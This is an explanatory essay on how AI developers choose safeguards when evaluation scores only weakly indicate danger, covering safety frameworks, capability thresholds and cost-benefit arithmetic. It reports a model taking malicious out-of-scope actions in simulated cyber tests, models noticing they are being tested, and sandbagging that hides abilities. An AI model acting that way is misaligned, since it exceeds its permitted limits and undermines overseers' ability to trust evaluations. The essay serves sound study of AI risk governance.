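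A targeted test can also show that a failure is possible without estimating how often it will happen in use. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model in simulated cybersecurity challenges. The model took malicious actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Because changing the instructions changed the rate thirtyfold, neither figure is a forecast of behaviour in use. The model also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. But the result is a good reason to state the scope clearly and restrict internet access, since both precautions are easy to take.

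A clean safety evaluation supports only a limited conclusion about how a model will behave after release. If a developer runs 10,000 targeted tests and finds no severe failures, it can be 95 percent confident only that the severe failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 under the same conditions. That limit also assumes that the model would behave the same way if it did not recognise that it was being tested.

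## How do developers decide on safeguards when a score only weakly indicates danger?

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous it is, and the tests that guide them are often weak. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe what they plan to do if a model's abilities reach some level. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like its own within a few months of its first version, in September 2023, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require something similar. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must decide beforehand how much risk they will accept, and leave a safety margin because their assessments may be wrong.

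### Thresholds and what they trigger

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to add safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists four. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each kind of danger it tracks, and OpenAI was still using both levels in August 2026.

| Developer | Threshold | Main safeguards planned |
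|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Similar protections for a wider range of uses |
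| Anthropic | The model has enough access and ability that it could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage | Public reports on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of the company's researchers, or has doubled the pace of progress | Logs of all critical development work, ambitious security research, outside review |
| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before release |
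| OpenAI | Critical: the model could open up new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |

Some frameworks also have an earlier warning level, a deliberately low cut score that produces more false alarms but fewer misses. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold on its tests, meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between current models and the dangerous level, but dropped the requirement in 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

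Most of these thresholds describe what a model could do, and no single test decides whether a model has reached one. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance but stopped in 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. Its staff now collect whatever evidence they have and argue from it, so a weak score is one piece of evidence among several. The chief executive and another senior official make the decision.

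### Acting because nobody could rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed weaker safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had shown this for earlier models but could not for Opus 4.

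Anthropic later explained that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

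Passing an easy test can still be evidence of danger. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and that 98 percent of dangerous models and half of harmless ones would pass a biology test. If the model fails, the chance drops to about 0.04 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 1.9 percent. That proves very little, but the developer loses the reassurance a failure would have given. Once harmless models pass about as often as dangerous ones, the estimate stays at about 1 percent whatever the result.

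OpenAI made a similar decision about biology. In June 2025 it announced stronger safeguards and more testing because its models were approaching the High level. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a web browser and other tools, as High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

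OpenAI's decision about cybersecurity a year later was more disruptive. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

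In each of these cases, the developer acted on a doubt about safety it could not resolve in time. This is reasonable if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Anthropic says it added its 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost to the company.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 was about the future, not the model it had just tested. Its fourth threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of its earlier rate of progress, and if automation of research could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one.

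Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's position changed in filings for its planned sale of shares. On 2 November the company wrote that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 9 November, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. On 10 November it wrote in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The last two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

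Anthropic relies on expectation because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind those scores is already finished. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

The measurements alone would not have settled the question. The research nonprofit METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's main estimate, that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Very roughly, the true figure is as likely to be above 2 as below it. METR attributed most of the change to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain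 it.

Other indicators were much harder to interpret. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress had only about doubled. Either the staff overestimated their gains or other parts of the work were holding progress back. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

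People who read the same evidence disagreed. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold already looked crossed. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who blamed Anthropic's heavy redactions for a lack of rigour in the published study. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it could be read in more than one way.

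The difference between 1.9 and 2 should hardly matter for the decision. Better logs, more monitoring and outside review of risk reports would be sensible precautions even if the chance of a doubling were well below 50 percent. A company shouldn't wait until it is sure, because keeping unnecessary logs is less harmful than losing track of its own research.

When a company acts on a forecast, outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing names no particular models and gives neither a size nor a date for the expected speed-up. The forecasts are among the withheld material. A company could use an equally uncheckable forecast of slower progress to put off a costly decision.

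### When safeguards are worth their cost

Suppose that safeguards cost 1, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the safeguards halve its probability. The units could be millions of dollars or anything else, because only the ratio matters. If the probability without safeguards is p, they prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × p × 1,000, so they are worth adding if p is above

cost / (share of risk removed × loss) = 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 percent.

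This is the action threshold again, for an action that only partly works.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 |

A score that raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent therefore justifies adding the safeguards, even though a catastrophe remains very unlikely. To do that, the score only needs to flag dangerous models three times as often as harmless ones. The employer's safety questionnaire, with r = .30, did slightly better than that when flagging the top 5 percent of workers.

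A score that lowers the estimated risk from 1 to 0.5 percent does not justify removing the safeguards, because 0.5 percent is still two and a half times the threshold. Removing them would save 1 and add an expected loss of 2.5.

The same threshold applies to adding and removing a safeguard, at least if switching has no downside. A score that lowered the estimated risk from 0.3 to 0.1 percent would justify removal. But weak tests are usually better at justifying adding safeguards than removing them, because a flag changes the estimate more than a clean result does.

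Suppose a test flags 10 percent of harmless models. If the estimated chance that a model is dangerous starts at 0.1 percent, a flag has to double it to reach the 0.2 percent threshold, so the test needs to flag only 20 percent of dangerous models. If the estimate starts at 0.4 percent, a clean result has to halve it. Since 90 percent of harmless models get a clean result, at most 45 percent of dangerous ones can, so the test has to catch at least 55 percent of them. If the estimate starts at 1 percent, the test has to catch at least 82 percent. A test that misses most dangerous models can therefore be good enough to justify adding safeguards when the estimate starts below the threshold, but too weak to justify dropping them when it starts above.

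Models that hide their abilities make this difference larger. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, among the risks for which it is still developing tests. Suppose half of dangerous models sandbag successfully, so a test that would otherwise catch 82 percent of dangerous models catches only 41 percent. A flag would still raise the estimated probability of danger from 0.1 percent to about 0.4 percent, enough to justify safeguards. A clean result would lower an estimate of 1 percent only to about 0.66 percent, more than three times the threshold for removing safeguards.

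The threshold also rises in proportion to the cost of the safeguards. If they cost 20 instead of 1, the threshold is 4 percent, and a score that raises the estimate to 0.3 percent leaves it far below that. A developer can therefore, without inconsistency, add a filter on weak evidence but refuse to halt all development on the same evidence.

### Does a large enough loss justify anything?

One objection is that if the possible loss is large enough, this arithmetic seems to justify any safeguard, however poor the score. If the loss is 1 million instead of 1,000, the threshold drops to 1 in 500,000, and hardly anyone could show that a new model's risk is lower than that. In an extreme case that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money.

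The best reply is that the costs of action can be enormous too. Suppose that strict filters would slow down vaccine researchers and so raise the probability of an equally large loss by q. If L is the size of the loss, the filters are worth adding only if

p > 2 × (q + 1 / L).

With q at 0.1 percent and L at 1,000, the threshold is 0.4 percent. As L grows, the threshold falls towards 0.2 percent but never below it. The objection works only if people imagine the worst possible result of doing nothing but count just the burden of acting.

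Anthropic's policy argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Hyperdimensional objects more broadly that fear of AI improving itself may lead to policies that ignore trade-offs with economic growth, national security and medical progress. These harms belong in the calculation, but the people who raise them also have to estimate them, and a developer that profits from continuing has a reason to overestimate the harm of a pause.

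A large potential loss can justify acting on a weakly predictive score, but not on one that doesn't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones at all. If both kinds fail a test equally often, a failure should not change the estimated risk. Anyone who still wants safeguards must believe that the risk was already above the threshold, and should defend that belief directly instead of citing the test. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens an enormous harm unless paid, has a similar problem. Strangers can make the threat whether or not it is true, so it is hardly any evidence.

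Reversible steps limit the damage from a false alarm. OpenAI could resume each paused project with Astra as soon as that project met the new security requirements, so a mistaken alarm would have caused some delay. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. When evidence is weak but better evidence is expected, a developer has good reason to start with steps it can undo.

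A temporary precaution can last a long time if better evidence never arrives. Anthropic added its stricter biology safeguards in May 2025, and its current policy is to maintain or improve them. Since each laboratory study is out of date before it ends, a developer that waits for proof of safety may wait indefinitely. Developers should therefore consider the drawbacks of a precaution over several years, even if they call it temporary.

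### Limits that developers can move

People can also protect themselves from bad arguments by setting limits before they see the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers agree on a capability threshold when they design a test, and that the threshold be clear enough for experts to agree on whether the results show that the model has crossed it. Otherwise people can always find a reason to dismiss a result they don't like, whether they are developers who want to release the model or critics who are worried about it.

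This has proved difficult in practice. Anthropic says its preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, four months before declaring it met. In the July revision, Anthropic settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. The threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. This change made the threshold harder to meet, though Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration.

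Companies have also changed what happens at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards before the next level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and its own risk reduction falls short of theirs. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

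OpenAI changed its rules for releasing models in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Under the new rules, it would release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. If a rival's model already makes the same harm possible, another one may add little risk. But two companies that reason this way can each use the other's release to justify its own.

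A published limit is still useful because outsiders can see when a company moves it. It would be more useful if someone outside the company had to approve the change. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company. This gives some protection against a hasty decision, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

### When a weak score serves as reassurance

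Critics of safety frameworks often worry that developers will use weak scores to declare dangerous models safe. A company gains more from a result that suggests its model is safe than from one that suggests danger, and a test that is too hard, too narrow or badly run can easily produce the first kind. For example, even very capable models often scored zero on Apollo Research's hardest precursor tasks.

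A statistically nonsignificant result can mislead in the same way. The laboratory trial in which AI help made no significant difference to novices can't justify removing safeguards from today's much stronger models.

Some dangers don't appear in any score. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named harms that somebody can measure. A model could get clean results on every listed danger and still be dangerous in a way that isn't listed. OpenAI is still developing tests for a second list of risks, including sandbagging and attempts to undermine safeguards, but those risks don't have thresholds yet.

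Developers also need to test their safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If the safeguards in the earlier example remove 10 percent of the risk instead of 50, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 1 percent. More importantly, the remaining danger is nearly as large as before. A developer that relies on these safeguards to justify releasing a high-risk model could be making the situation worse.

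### What false alarms cost users and researchers

When a developer adds a filter on weak evidence, a mistake mostly hurts users with harmless questions. Suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them are attempts to make a weapon. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other conversations will stop 95 attempts and about 50,000 harmless conversations, or more than 500 harmless conversations for each attempt it stops.

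That may well be a good trade if a blocked student loses five minutes. It is a worse one if many of the blocked users are working on vaccines or looking for the cause of an outbreak, because these users most need detailed answers about dangerous organisms. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its filters. If vetted researchers accounted for 60 percent of the false alarms, exempting them all would reduce the number to about 20,000. The developer would then depend on its vetting, since a malicious researcher with an exemption would face no filter.

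The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Someone who wants to repair a flaw often has to show first that an attacker could exploit it. A filter that blocks these questions may protect a system from one attacker but leave its owner unaware of the flaw that the next attacker uses.

Gekker and colleagues warn that if an evaluation is too strict and raises too many false alarms, people may lose trust in it and ignore it when a real danger appears. Similarly, Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty about whether models had really crossed the thresholds weakened its public case. Weak evidence may be enough for a company to add its own filter but not enough to persuade others to do the same.

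### What a real calculation would need

The figures of 1, 1,000 and one half are invented, and no developer has good estimates to replace them. The probability is the hardest to estimate. An employer can compare hundreds of workers' scores with their accidents, but there are only a few dozen leading AI models, and none has caused a catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe. If developers had released 50 comparable models without a catastrophe, they could be 95 percent confident only that the risk per model was below about 6 percent, which is 30 times the threshold in the example. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.2 percent, they would need about 1,500 releases without a catastrophe. Newer models also differ so much from older ones that such a count would be weak evidence of the newer models' risk.

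Nobody can calculate a validity coefficient for a test of catastrophic risk, because no catastrophe has occurred. Researchers can only correlate test scores with a milder outcome, such as success on a laboratory task or in a simulated cyberattack, and then judge how that outcome relates to the real danger.

Safeguards also hide what would have happened without them, just as the safety course made the employer's riskiest workers look safe. If a developer filters a model's answers and nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the filter may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. Removing the filter to find out would be reckless. Developers can learn something by studying blocked attempts or giving trusted testers an unfiltered model, but they still can't tell how many of the blocked attempts would have succeeded.

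The other inputs are uncertain too. If the loss could be 100 to 10,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards might remove 10 to 90 percent of the risk, the threshold could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 10 percent. Developers can narrow this range by measuring what the safeguards cost and how often skilled attackers get past them, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

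Developers may not need exact figures for the risk or the threshold. If the people involved agree that the threshold is between 0.05 and 0.5 percent and the risk is between 1 and 3 percent, they should add the safeguards wherever the true figures fall within those ranges. If the two ranges overlap, more evidence could change the decision and may be worth gathering. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but not to state a probability or a cost. Without rough ranges for both, readers can't tell whether they disagree with the company about the evidence or about how much risk is acceptable.

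The forecast behind Anthropic's November decision is easier to check than most because later measurements will show whether progress doubled, whereas nobody can observe a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe. If Anthropic published the forecast once it was no longer commercially sensitive, outsiders could check its accuracy and decide how much to trust the next one.
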